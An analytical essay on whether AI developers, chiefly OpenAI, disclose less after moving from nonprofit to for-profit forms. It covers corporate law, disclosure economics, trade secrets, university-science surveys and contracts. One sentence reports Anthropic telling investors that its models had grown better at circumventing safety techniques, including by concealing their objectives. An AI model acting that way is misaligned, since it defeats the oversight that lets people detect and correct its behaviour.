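# How a shift from nonprofit to for-profit structure affects what AI developers disclose

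## Corporate forms, kinds of disclosure and the causal question

AI developers, the organisations that train general-purpose AI models, take different legal forms and vary widely in how much they publish about their work. A common claim is that a developer discloses less when it gives up nonprofit status, or a promise of openness, and becomes a business. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, prompted this claim. When it began as a nonprofit in December 2015, OpenAI (2015) promised that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work" and that it would share any patents with the world. Fortune (2015) contrasted the plan with research tied to commercial interests, though such research was often published too. When OpenAI moved most of its staff into a for-profit subsidiary in March 2019, TechCrunch opened its report by remarking that OpenAI "may not be quite so open going forward".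 OpenAI now publishes much less about how it builds its models than it did in its early years, but it is harder to establish whether the change of legal form caused this.

### Four corporate forms

Corporate forms differ in who controls the organisation, who may receive its profits and whom its directors must serve.

A nonprofit has no shareholders. A board controls it and usually chooses its own successors, and the directors must serve the organisation's stated purpose. A nonprofit may sell things, earn a surplus and pay its managers well. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (Hwang and Lund, 2025) gives examples that look much like ordinary businesses, including the American motoring association AAA. But a nonprofit may not distribute its profits to owners. The IRS, the US federal tax authority, says that no part of a charity's net earnings may go to the benefit of a private shareholder or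 individual.

OpenAI devised the capped-profit subsidiary in 2019 and kept it until 2025. As OpenAI (2019) described it, the nonprofit's board controlled a for-profit company that could take investors' money and give employees a stake. Investors and employees could receive profits up to a limit, which was 100 times the investment for the first round, and everything above the limit belonged to the nonprofit. The company's first duty was to the OpenAI Charter, its statement of principles, even if investors lost their whole stake. Only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

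A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company owned by stockholders, who receive its profits without a cap and normally elect its board. Directors of a traditional Delaware corporation have no statutory duty to consider anyone but the stockholders (Practical Law, 2020). Under section 365 of the Delaware Code, PBC directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. The difference is clearest when someone offers to buy the company. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the law professor Stavros Gadinis says that Elon Musk's offer for Twitter was so high that its directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing it. By contrast, Delaware's Court of Chancery held that PBC directors need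 not pursue the highest price to the exclusion of the public benefit, according to Law360's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026).

However, outsiders can do little to enforce this duty. Under the same section of the code, directors owe no duty to a person because of that person's interest in the public benefit. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and is itself a PBC, conceded in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the form lets directors balance interests but does not make them accountable to anyone except stockholders. A PBC's board may therefore give openness a great deal of weight or hardly any.

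OpenAI's for-profit arm has been a PBC since October 2025. OpenAI's *Our structure* says that when the change took effect, the nonprofit held 26% of the company, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees and other investors 47%. All of them hold ordinary stock, with no cap on returns. Yet the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the PBC. This power is separate from its 26% stake, so Alnoor Ebrahim, who teaches management at Tufts University, is wrong to infer from the stake that the nonprofit gave up nearly three-quarters of its control. He gives a better reason to doubt the nonprofit's control when he notes that all but one of the Foundation's directors sat on both boards and so had to oversee themselves. On safety decisions, the PBC's directors have a narrower duty than usual, because they are not allowed to consider stockholders' financial interests, as Not For Private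 Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, points out.

A listed company sells its shares to the public on a stock exchange. Listing changes who can own a company and what it must report, but not its legal form, and both ordinary corporations and PBCs can list. In the simplest case, public shareholders elect the board and receive the profits, and the directors serve their interests. Founders can keep control through special shares, as Anthropic's did when it listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), its seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the vote through a single share, and an independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, holds another share that elects four of the seven directors. The trust nominates the director for the fourth of those seats, Boston 25 News explains,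 but a board committee that the founders will probably control must consent to any appointment or removal. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that Nasdaq's rules exempt Anthropic from having an independent committee for this purpose, and that its president, a co-founder, sits on the committee.

| Developer | Form at founding | Form in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Nonprofit (2015) | PBC under a nonprofit's control, not listed |
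| Anthropic | PBC (2021) | PBC, listed |
| xAI | PBC (2023) | Part of SpaceX, a listed company |
| Google DeepMind | For-profit company (2010) | Part of Alphabet, a listed company |
| Meta | For-profit company (2004) | Listed company |
| DeepSeek | For-profit company (2023) | For-profit company |
| Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) | Nonprofit (2014) | Nonprofit |

OpenAI is the only developer in this list that went from nonprofit to for-profit, so there is only one conversion to study. It may also go public soon. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* (2026) reported that the company filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026. Anthropic is useful because it shows a developer going public while keeping its original corporate form.

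### What the rule on profits is supposed to do

In *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980), the law professor Henry Hansmann gave the leading account of why people would want a business that cannot distribute profits to owners. Buyers find it hard to judge the quality of some services, such as hospital care, nursing homes and education. A for-profit provider can cut quality without the buyer noticing, and its owners keep the savings. A nonprofit's managers cannot keep the savings, so they have less reason to cut quality. Buyers who understand this will trust the nonprofit more, and its legal form gives them an assurance they could not get by contract. Hansmann called buyers' inability to secure quality by contract "contract failure".

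General-purpose AI models seem to fit the description. A user can judge an answer, up to a point, but cannot see the data behind the model, the tests run before its release or the results the developer left out. By Hansmann's reasoning, a nonprofit developer gains less by hiding bad news, so when it converts, the public loses an assurance about things it cannot check. But this theory is about trustworthiness and bears only indirectly on how much a developer publishes. A nonprofit could be honest and still disclose very little, and people who trust the nonprofit form might even ask for less proof.

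Legal scholars have disputed the contract-failure theory almost from the start. Ellman (1982), in *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, argued that it helps to explain nonprofits that live on donations but confuses the analysis of those that serve customers. OpenAI has been in both positions, starting with $1 billion in pledges from donors and later acquiring paying users. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) goes further and denies that nonprofits are generally more trustworthy. It argues that nonprofits will cheat too, because poor work takes less effort and managers who cannot take profits can still take leisure. This objection applies directly to disclosure, because documenting a training run is laborious and earns a nonprofit's managers nothing.

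Hwang and Lund raise a different objection. Nonprofits control successful makers of beer, chocolate and furniture (Carlsberg, Hershey and IKEA), and buyers can judge these products without a legal guarantee. They attribute the companies' success to a shared purpose, which directs managers and motivates employees, and so replaces some of the supervision that shareholders would otherwise provide. If they are right, much of what looks like the effect of a legal form may come from the aims of the people who chose it.

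### Three kinds of disclosure

A developer can disclose less of one kind of information without disclosing less of another. Technical disclosure is published information about the data, computing power, size, architecture and training method used to build a model. For example, OpenAI disclosed in its 2020 paper on the language model GPT-3 that the model had 175 billion parameters, the values that training adjusts. Some developers also release open weights, which let anyone download the trained parameters, but they may not release the training data and code.

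Safety disclosure covers a model's risks, tests, safeguards and incidents. Developers usually provide this information in a system card published with the model, but it also appears in other documents. One is the S-1, a registration document that a company files with the securities regulator before selling shares to the public in the United States. According to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic told investors in its S-1 that its models had become better at circumventing some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives.

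Organisational disclosure covers a developer's finances, ownership, governance and contracts. KSL's *Artificial intelligence giant Anthropic files papers to sell shares to the public* gives an example from the same 335-page S-1, a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. Nonprofits also make such disclosures. Ebrahim learned from a public tax form that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement.

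A developer can easily disclose more of one kind of information and less of another. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a long account of risks and tests but withheld the model's size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. Readers of Anthropic's S-1 can learn who elects the directors but not how to train Claude. Gadinis expects Anthropic's listing to bring out "a lot more information", partly because securities law requires it and partly because investors will ask. If that proves correct, becoming more commercial will have increased Anthropic's organisational disclosure, whether or not its technical disclosure changes. The claim about OpenAI is most plausible as a claim about technical disclosure.

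### Four possible causes

Suppose first that legal form determines how much a developer discloses, because directors who must serve investors will guard whatever makes the investors' shares valuable. Disclosure should then fall soon after a change of form and stay fairly steady between changes. For OpenAI, the relevant dates are March 2019, when investors gained a right to profits, and October 2025, when the cap on those profits was removed. Nonprofits should also publish more than companies of similar size and revenue, and developers founded as for-profits should have been secretive from the start. That last prediction already looks doubtful, because commercially guided researchers were publishing papers in 2015.

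Commercialisation means earning revenue from models and raising money from investors, much of which a developer can do without changing its legal form. Its effect on disclosure should therefore be measured against the dates of product launches and funding rounds. In March 2019 OpenAI had a for-profit subsidiary but was working, by its own account, on new technology and "not commercial products"; it began selling access to its models in 2020. If disclosure fell only after sales began, that would be evidence that commercialisation, rather than legal form, was the cause. If commercialisation is the cause, developers that sell access to a model should also disclose less than those that earn their money in other ways, such as advertising, and a nonprofit that sold access should withhold about as much as a company does.

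When models are expensive to train, competition could make even a developer with little interest in profit secretive. Economists call the loss a developer suffers when rivals use its information a proprietary cost, and this loss grows as training becomes more expensive. If this explanation is right, disclosure should shrink as training costs rise and close rivals appear. It should shrink at about the same time for all the leading developers, whatever their corporate form, while those further behind keep publishing because they have no lead to protect. Revenue alone would not be enough to produce secrecy, since a developer with many customers and no serious rival could still be open.

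Safety concerns could also explain why developers disclose less. In its April 2018 Charter, eleven months before it announced its capped-profit subsidiary, OpenAI wrote that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing, and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. If safety is the real cause, developers would start withholding information when their models acquire dangerous abilities. They would hold back details that could help someone misuse or copy a dangerous model and release harmless ones, so safety disclosure would grow while technical disclosure shrank. Nonprofits with equally capable models would withhold the same details. A developer's stated motives are weak evidence, because a developer with commercial reasons for secrecy can also cite safety.

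At OpenAI these causes are hard to separate because some of them brought about others. OpenAI justified the 2019 subsidiary by the billions of dollars it would need for computing power and staff. In late 2024, Ebrahim notes, investors put in $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI converted to a more conventional for-profit structure. In a letter OpenAI (2025) published, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that capped profits had made sense when a single effort to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) might dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". Cost and competition therefore helped to cause the change of form. The new form may still have contributed to changes in disclosure, since a pure nonprofit could hardly have raised such sums and, without them, would have had fewer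 secrets worth keeping. Isolating the effect of form would require knowing whether OpenAI would have published more as a nonprofit with the same revenue, rivals and costs.

Nobody can observe what OpenAI would have disclosed without its change in structure, so other developers have to serve as imperfect comparisons. People who care about openness may both choose the nonprofit form and publish a great deal, in which case a gap between Ai2 and Google would reflect the founders' purpose as much as legal form. Also, no nonprofit without a for-profit arm trains models at anything near the cost of those from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so none has faced the same temptation to withhold information.

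## How selling models changes the costs and benefits of disclosure

A developer that publishes a training method bears a proprietary cost, which is the loss it suffers when rivals use the method. Finding a better way to train a model takes many experiments, and most of them fail. A rival that reads the paper pays only for the version that works, so it can release a comparable model sooner and charge less for it. The first developer then loses customers or cuts its prices, recovers less of what it spent on research, and has a harder time persuading investors to fund its next model.

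A developer that sells nothing has no customers to lose by publishing its research, and if its purpose is to advance the field, it may even count a rival's progress as a success. Once it depends on sales, publishing the same research can help rivals take its customers. Legal form matters here only indirectly, since a nonprofit also has a reason not to help rivals if it sells access to its models or believes that it must stay ahead of less careful developers.

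According to the Spanish business school IESE, Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff in 2023 that OpenAI had kept up with Google's work by reading its papers and had used some of its discoveries to create ChatGPT. From then on, Google would keep findings in-house until its products were ready. The T in GPT stands for "transformer", a design that Google researchers published in 2017. Google was a for-profit company that made most of its money from advertising both when it published that design and when it became more guarded. The difference was that a competitor had since built a popular product with the help of Google's papers.

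Proprietary cost can be low. A rival may lack the computing power, data or staff to use a published method, or may be about to find the method anyway, in which case secrecy would delay it by only a few weeks. The cost is highest for a developer that is well ahead of several rivals, all with the resources to use what it publishes.

### Verrecchia's model of voluntary disclosure

Withholding information can also hurt a company, because investors tend to suspect that the information is bad. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of teaching notes from Stanford University, uses an example to show how this suspicion can push everyone to disclose. Students' grade averages run evenly from 2.0 to 4.0, and at first only those with 3.8 or more report theirs. Employers assume that a silent student has the average of the rest, 2.9, so every student between 2.9 and 3.8 does better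 by reporting. Once they report, the average of those still silent drops to 2.45, which gives the students just above 2.45 a reason to report as well, and so on down to the bottom. Economists call this process unravelling. It implies that companies will disclose everything, but in practice they clearly do not.

In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia published what became the standard explanation of why companies stop short of disclosing everything. *Essays on Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 2001) later restated the model and reviewed the objections to it. In the model, a company's managers know something about its value that investors do not. They can reveal it truthfully or say nothing, and they want investors to value the company as highly as possible today. Revealing it costs the company a fixed amount, c, because competitors can use the information. If the company stays silent, investors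 value it at the average of all the companies that would choose to stay silent.

The managers therefore compare two numbers. If they disclose a value of x, investors value the company at x minus c. If they stay silent, investors value it at the average of the silent group. At some threshold, T, the two are equal, and managers disclose only when the value lies above it:

T − c = the average of all values below T

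Suppose values are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The average value below T is then T/2, so T − c = T/2 and T = 2c.

| Cost of disclosure (c) | Companies stay silent below | Share that stays silent | Value investors assign to silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 20% | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 60% | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 100% | 0.5 |

Raising the cost of disclosure from 0.1 to 0.3 thus raises the share of companies that stay silent from 20% to 60%. A company worth 0.5 discloses at the lower cost, because disclosure leaves it with 0.4, while investors would value it at 0.1 if it stayed silent. At the higher cost it stays silent, because disclosure would leave it with 0.2, and investors now value silent companies at 0.3.

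Investors value silent companies more highly because better companies have joined them. If investors had kept valuing silent companies at 0.1, the higher cost of disclosure would have raised the threshold only to 0.4. But the companies that newly fall silent are worth more than those already silent, so they raise the group's average value. This makes silence look less suspicious, and even better companies choose it, until the threshold settles at 0.6. Something similar may happen among AI developers. Customers and investors will wonder why a developer withholds the size of its model if all the others publish theirs, but they can infer little from the omission when most developers do the same.

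Verrecchia points out that the model also explains why firms delay disclosure, since proprietary costs fall over time. A method that gave its owner a lead in spring may be widely known by winter, when publishing it would do little competitive harm.

A company in this model would do best to promise in advance never to disclose. Smith explains that investors value the company correctly on average whether or not it discloses, so disclosure doesn't raise the expected price and its cost is a pure loss to the company. The public may still gain from disclosure, since information that hurts the company can help everyone else. A blanket rule against publishing architecture or data can therefore make commercial sense even for a developer with good results. OpenAI cited competition, along with safety, as its reason for withholding such details about GPT-4.

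### Where the model fits AI developers badly

The managers in Verrecchia's model care only about the current share price, and a nonprofit has no shares. Taken literally, the model implies that a nonprofit would withhold anything with even a slight disclosure cost, because it would gain nothing by revealing it. OpenAI promised the opposite when it was founded as a nonprofit. Nonprofits have reasons to publish that the model leaves out, including their stated purpose, their donors' wishes and their researchers' careers. When a nonprofit becomes a business, c may rise, but the reasons for disclosing also change, and the arithmetic above includes only the rise in c.

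Unlisted companies fit Verrecchia's model somewhat better. They raise money often, and Verrecchia names a planned share issue as one reason managers would care about the company's current value. Yet an unlisted developer can show its results to investors privately and get the higher valuation without informing its rivals. Managers in the model do not have that option.

The assumption that disclosure has a fixed cost is also unrealistic, which Smith says is a common criticism. A developer loses little by revealing a small trick for speeding up training, but it might lose its lead by revealing the method behind a leading AI model. Smith mentions a 1990 model by Wagenhofer in which another party is more likely to take an action that harms the company when the company's news is better. In some outcomes of that model, the company discloses only its middling news. This seems closer to AI research,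 where developers have the most reason to hide their best methods.

In Smith's account, companies readily disclose news that discourages competitors and hold back news that encourages them. Publishing a high score on a public test impresses investors and lets rivals see that they are behind, but not how to catch up. Publishing a training recipe also impresses investors, but it helps rivals. A developer that advertises its scores and withholds its recipe behaves much as this theory predicts.

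Two more of Verrecchia's assumptions are a particular problem for safety disclosure. The first is that anything companies disclose is true, because auditors or courts would punish a lie, but few outsiders can check a developer's account of its own tests. The second is that investors know managers have the information, but people outside an AI company often cannot tell whether it withheld a bad test result or never ran the test. Smith describes a 1985 model by Dye in which this kind of doubt allows companies to hide bad news even when disclosure is free, because nobody can tell a company with bad news from one with no news.

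Whether competition increases secrecy depends on the setting. Verrecchia reports that disclosure rises with competition in some models where a company faces possible new entrants, but falls in some models of established competitors. AI developers face both kinds of competition, and nobody has measured the cost of disclosure, c, for any of them. The disclosure model explains how a modest rise in c could produce a large rise in secrecy, but it is not evidence that this happened at OpenAI.

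### Trade secrets, patents and copyright

A business has two main legal ways to protect an invention, and they have opposite effects on disclosure. A patent gives its owner an exclusive right for up to 20 years from the filing date. In return, the owner must publish a description from which a skilled person could reproduce the invention. In the United States, trade secret law protects information that is valuable because others do not know it, provided that the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Publishing the information permanently ends this protection.

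Secrecy suits training methods better than patents do. A developer would struggle to enforce a patent on a training method because it can rarely see which methods rivals use in their data centres, and publishing the patent would reveal the method to everyone. Patent offices often take two years or more to decide on an application, by which time the method may be out of date. American courts also refuse patents on abstract ideas, including mathematical formulas. Trade secrecy, however, gives no protection against a rival that finds the same method independently. A developer therefore has a reason to withhold even details that may not be much use on their own, such as a model's size or the computing power behind it, because they narrow a rival's search for the method.

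Corporate form makes little difference to patent or trade secret protection. Universities, which are mostly public or nonprofit, own many patents. But trade secret law requires that information have economic value because it is secret, and a developer that sells nothing may find this hard to show. Commercialisation therefore probably increases how much of a developer's knowledge the law will protect, and so how much the developer can lose by publishing. OpenAI's founding promise to share any patents with the world was compatible with publishing its research, since patents are public documents, but relying on trade secrecy would have conflicted with publishing.

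The choice between patents and secrecy also affects how long information stays hidden. In most countries, an inventor who publishes before applying for a patent loses the right to one, so researchers who want a patent hold back a paper until they have filed. The owner of a trade secret, however, may keep it hidden for as long as it has value.

Disclosing training data carries a different risk, because the owners of the data may sue. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) write that competition made developers more secretive about their data, partly to gain an advantage and partly to avoid liability. A developer that names a collection of pirated books in a research paper gives the books' authors much of the evidence they need to sue. If it discloses only that it used "books", they have to infer the rest from what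 the model can reproduce, or persuade a court to order disclosure. Blankvoort and colleagues also found that small open-source teams had published adequate summaries of their training data, which suggests that the work of describing a dataset is not the main obstacle.

How a developer obtained its training data can matter more legally than its use of that data for training. *Between Copyright and Computer Science* (Desai and Riedl, 2024) argues that developers have a strong claim to fair use, an exception in American copyright law, when they train software on protected works, but that it is much riskier to assume this claim covers hundreds of thousands of illegally copied books. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. A full account of a model's training data would reveal such sources.

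Selling a model increases legal risk. When American courts decide whether a use is fair, they consider whether it is commercial or for nonprofit educational purposes, and whether it harms the market for the original work. Desai and Riedl observe that custom and practical limits restrain academic projects, whereas commercial projects use so many resources that they almost inevitably affect markets. A nonprofit might have a better defence than a company for using the same dataset, but it would be unwise to rely on that defence if it then sold access to the model.

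Fear of lawsuits and fear of rivals should lead to different patterns of secrecy. A developer worried only about copyright would hide its data but could publish its architecture, computing power and training method. Some companies that release open weights do roughly this. A developer worried about rivals would want to hide all of these. So when a developer withholds only its data, competition is a less convincing explanation than it looks, although data can also be a commercial asset.

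### Why businesses still publish

Companies published more and more AI research for years, although they would have published none if proprietary cost were the only consideration. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) examined 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences and found that companies, especially large technology companies, had participated increasingly since 2012, when deep learning began its unexpected rise. *Why do firms publish?* (Rotolo, Camerani and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 164 studies of companies in many industries and concluded that companies publish to get access to outside knowledge, attract and keep researchers, support their intellectual property strategy, build a reputation and help sell their products.

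Recruitment has been an especially strong reason for AI companies to publish. Many of the field's best-known researchers came from universities, where a scientist's standing depends on published work, and they wanted to keep publishing after they moved to companies such as Google and Facebook. Published papers also help researchers find their next job. A company that forbids publishing must therefore offer something else, such as higher pay or more computing power. But if the other leading developers forbid it too, researchers who want to work on the most capable models can't find a more open employer, and the company loses few recruits by being secretive. Rotolo and colleagues list a founder with an academic background among the factors that make a company more likely to publish, which suggests that some of the openness of young AI developers came from their founders.

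A company may also want outsiders to adopt its tools. Google released the programming framework TensorFlow and Facebook released PyTorch, and both became standard tools for AI research. Each company could then hire people who already knew its software and benefit from improvements that outsiders made. A framework for building models is also much less sensitive than the recipe for a particular model.

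Some releases hurt a competitor more than they hurt the company that makes them. A company that earns its money from advertising, cloud services or hardware can publish open weights and lose little revenue, while a rival that charges for access must now compete with a free product. This may be one reason why for-profit companies such as Meta and DeepSeek have released models that cost a lot to train. Companies also publish inventions to block patents, because a rival cannot claim an invention as new once it has been described in public. Rotolo and colleagues call this defensive publishing and report that it can have a major effect on patent races.

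Customers also give developers a reason to disclose. A bank or hospital that builds a model into its services has to answer to regulators and clients for what the model does, so it will ask about tests, safeguards and the legal status of the training data. Companies that sell mainly to businesses have accordingly scored well on the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Selling models can therefore increase disclosure about safety and, to some extent, data. It does much less for disclosure of training methods, because these customers have no use for them. Large customers can also ask for information in confidence, in which case the public doesn't learn it.

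Investors also affect what companies disclose. IESE describes scientific papers as a credible signal of a company's research progress, but adds that they also inform competitors. Whether publishing is worthwhile depends largely on the complementary assets, as economists call them, that a competitor would need to use the paper. Philipp Hartmann, who wrote a thesis on data as a source of competitive advantage, proposes that data is one such asset, and that it partly explains why companies' AI research grew strongly while corporate science in general declined. A company with exclusive data could publish an algorithm and still be the only one able to make full use of it. Hartmann's argument assumes that the general decline is real, but Rotolo and colleagues call it an open question. Their evidence of growth in particular research areas includes a 2020 paper on AI by Hartmann and Joachim Henkel.

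Hartmann's idea may also help explain why companies that published freely in the 2010s later became more guarded. Large language models learn mostly from text that rivals with enough money can gather from the internet, and those rivals can also buy the same chips. They then lack only the method, which a paper would give them. A company could therefore become more secretive without any change in its legal form, its owners or its desire for profit.

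### Evidence from university science

Researchers at the same university work under one legal form but differ in their commercial ties. If those with commercial ties are more secretive than their colleagues, the university's legal form cannot be the reason.

The best-known surveys, by Harvard health policy researcher David Blumenthal and colleagues, covered life scientists in the United States. Blumenthal (1997) reported on a questionnaire sent to 3,394 faculty members at the 50 universities with the most funding from the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research. Of the 2,167 who replied, 19.8% had delayed publishing results by more than six months at least once in the previous three years. Their reasons included applying for a patent, protecting a scientific lead and slowing the spread of unwelcome results. Of the same respondents, 8.9% had refused to share results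 with other university scientists.

Researchers with industry relationships had 1.34 times the odds of delaying publication that other faculty had. For those commercialising university research, the odds ratio was 3.15. If 15% of researchers without such activity had delayed a paper, that ratio would imply a rate of about 36%, not 45%, among otherwise similar researchers with it. The ratio for industry relationships would imply only about 19%. Delay was thus more strongly associated with commercialising one's own research than with having an industry partner. Commercialisation was also associated with refusing to share results, with an odds ratio of 2.45. Even so, withholding was not widespread among life scientists, according to the survey.

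Industry funding did not generally reduce how much scientists published. In a survey of 2,052 life science faculty in 1994 and 1995, Blumenthal, Campbell and Causino (1996) found that those with industry funding had published more articles in the previous three years than those without it. However, faculty who received more than two-thirds of their research support from industry published less than those who received a smaller share. Faculty with industry funding were also about three times as likely as those without it to report that their work had resulted in trade secrets (14.5% against 4.7%). A scientist, or by extension a developer, can therefore publish a great deal and still withhold the most valuable results, which a count of papers would not show.

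Some research was withheld because its results were unwelcome, not to protect an invention. Kneller, Mongeon and colleagues (2014), in *Industry-University Collaborations in Canada, Japan, the UK and USA*, note that 28% of the delays in the 1997 survey served to slow the spread of undesired results, whether a sponsor insisted or the researchers censored themselves. They recall that the drug company Boots tried to stop the University of California at San Francisco from publishing a study that found the company's thyroid medicine, Synthroid, no more effective than cheaper versions. Boots was protecting its sales rather than a method. In a follow-up survey in 2006, 5% of faculty with industry funding reported a delay of more than six months to slow the spread of undesired results, against 1% of other faculty. For AI, the closest parallel is a safety test that a product fails. Publishing the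 result might drive customers away even if rivals learned nothing from it.

Results from Germany are similar but more striking. Czarnitzki, Grimpe and Toole (2011), in *Delay and secrecy*, used a 2008 survey of academics at universities and nonprofit research institutes, with a final sample of 1,060. Among those with industry sponsors, 41% reported a partial or complete ban on publishing some of their research, compared with 7% of those with only other outside sponsors. A 10% increase in industry's share of a researcher's outside funding was associated with a 4.4 percentage point increase in the probability of delay or secrecy.

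None of this proves that commercial ties cause secrecy. Blumenthal, Gluck and Louis (1986) gave the same caution about their survey of biotechnology faculty, which also found more trade secrets among those with industry money. Scientists who care little about publishing may be more likely to accept such money. Czarnitzki and colleagues tried to correct for this by using age and gender to predict who received outside funding, on the assumption that neither affects secrecy directly. The link between industry money and secrecy remained after the correction, and neither age nor gender affected secrecy in their German data. But *Data withholding in genetics and the other life sciences* (2006), which covered 1,849 American scientists, found that men were more likely to withhold information. If that holds more widely, the correction is less reliable.

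In the American study, mentors who discouraged sharing and bad past experiences with sharing also predicted withholding, as did ties to industry. In the previous three years, 44% of geneticists and 32% of other life scientists admitted to at least one of 13 forms of withholding. Competition for scientific credit, which also leads scientists with nothing to sell to withhold their work, may account for some of this. Czarnitzki and colleagues could not measure how competitive the researchers thought their fields were, but they cite other studies that link stronger competition to greater secrecy.

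The evidence is thinner than the number of publications suggests. Czarnitzki and colleagues count only three surveys behind five of the papers by Blumenthal's group. About a third of the scientists approached did not reply, and those who did were reporting on their own conduct, so the surveys probably understate withholding. In *Data withholding and the next generation of scientists*, a 2003 survey of 1,077 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in the life sciences, 23.0% said they had asked for information, data or materials from published research and been refused, but only 7.9% said they had refused a request about their own. Part of that gap may be because trainees receive few requests. Czarnitzki and colleagues also cite a survey of biomedical researchers that found no relationship between industry funding and whether scientists met requests for research materials.

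Patents are valuable in the life sciences, so researchers there have a reason to delay a paper and later a reason to release it, whereas an AI developer that relies on trade secrecy may never publish. The surveys may therefore understate secrecy among AI developers, whose researchers also have no university to defend their right to publish.

Kneller and colleagues interviewed 90 companies about their work with universities. In Canada, Britain and the United States, disputes over publication were frequent when a project had a narrow, well-defined aim and rare when the research was exploratory. Company sponsors accepted open publication as long as the work was far from anything they planned to sell, which suggests that commercial pressure is strongest when research is close to a product.

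## How agreements with investors, staff and evaluators restrict disclosure

A developer that takes outside money signs contracts that affect what it can publish. Investors earn a return only if the company keeps something it can sell, so they may want rights to its technology and a say in who else gets it. To keep their equity, a stake in the company or its profits, employees may have to accept limits on what they can say. Outside evaluators usually sign confidentiality terms before a developer lets them examine an unreleased model. The restrictions tied to investment and equity depend on having investors or equity, but a nonprofit could just as easily require confidentiality from evaluators.

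### Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, four months after OpenAI announced its capped-profit subsidiary. OpenAI said that building a product to cover its costs would change its focus, so it planned to license some of its technology instead. Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling that technology. In September 2020 Microsoft took an exclusive licence to GPT-3, which gave it access to the model itself, while other customers could only send requests through OpenAI's service.

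OpenAI had already published its paper on GPT-3 when it licensed the model exclusively to Microsoft in 2020, so the licence did not keep the model's size or training method secret. It did make OpenAI unlikely to release the weights, because an exclusive licence to a model is worth little once anyone can download it.

OpenAI and Microsoft published a fuller summary of their terms in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured. Microsoft kept rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. It kept rights to OpenAI's research, meaning the confidential methods used to develop its models, until 2030 or until an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had built AGI, whichever came first. The companies also said that OpenAI could now release open weights for models that met certain capability criteria, but they did not list the criteria.

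OpenAI probably needed that permission because its contract with Microsoft limited the release of weights. The earlier limits cannot have been absolute, since OpenAI had released two open-weight models in August 2025. The summary listed no right for Microsoft to approve or delay papers and no promise by OpenAI to keep its methods secret, but the contract itself may include such terms, which are common in technology licences. Even without them, OpenAI had a reason to hesitate before publishing, because Microsoft was paying partly for methods that Microsoft's rivals could not see. This does not prove that Microsoft ever stopped OpenAI from publishing.

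The partnership had a clearer effect on what OpenAI disclosed about its organisation. In December 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had privately agreed to count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. OpenAI had told the public that its board would decide when it had reached AGI and that Microsoft's licence would not cover it. The private agreement affected both promises, and the public learned of it from a leak.

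A nonprofit could have signed a similar licence, because a licensee has to pay but doesn't have to be a shareholder. Universities, for example, often license inventions exclusively to companies. But a nonprofit could not have offered Microsoft a share of its profits, and with less money at stake, Microsoft would have had less reason to care what OpenAI published.

### Employee equity and the 2024 exit agreements

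The capped-profit subsidiary also let OpenAI pay its staff partly in equity, through units that gave them a right to some of the company's profits. Employees earned these units gradually, as they vested, and would normally expect to keep the vested ones after leaving. Technology workers often accept lower salaries in return for equity, which can make up most of their pay, according to Business Insider.

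In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed that OpenAI had used employees' vested equity to discourage them from criticising the company after they left. Willison (2024) quotes Piper's description of the exit agreement, which barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it or later broke it could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars. Piper later obtained a termination letter, quoted on Hasnain's personal website, that gave a departing employee 60 days to sign a release or lose their equity.

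The threat applied to people who left with vested units. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the provision dated from 2019, the year OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary. Former researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign and believed he had lost his equity as a result, which Futurism describes as probably a huge sum.

OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. In a post reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, Altman apologised and wrote that he had not known about the provision but should have. Vox then published company documents that Altman had signed in April 2023, along with a termination letter signed by Kwon. The signatures make Altman's account harder to believe, though executives sometimes sign documents without reading them closely.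 Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, told a court that Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew. Markov, who had by then joined Anthropic, a competitor, made the declaration as part of a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

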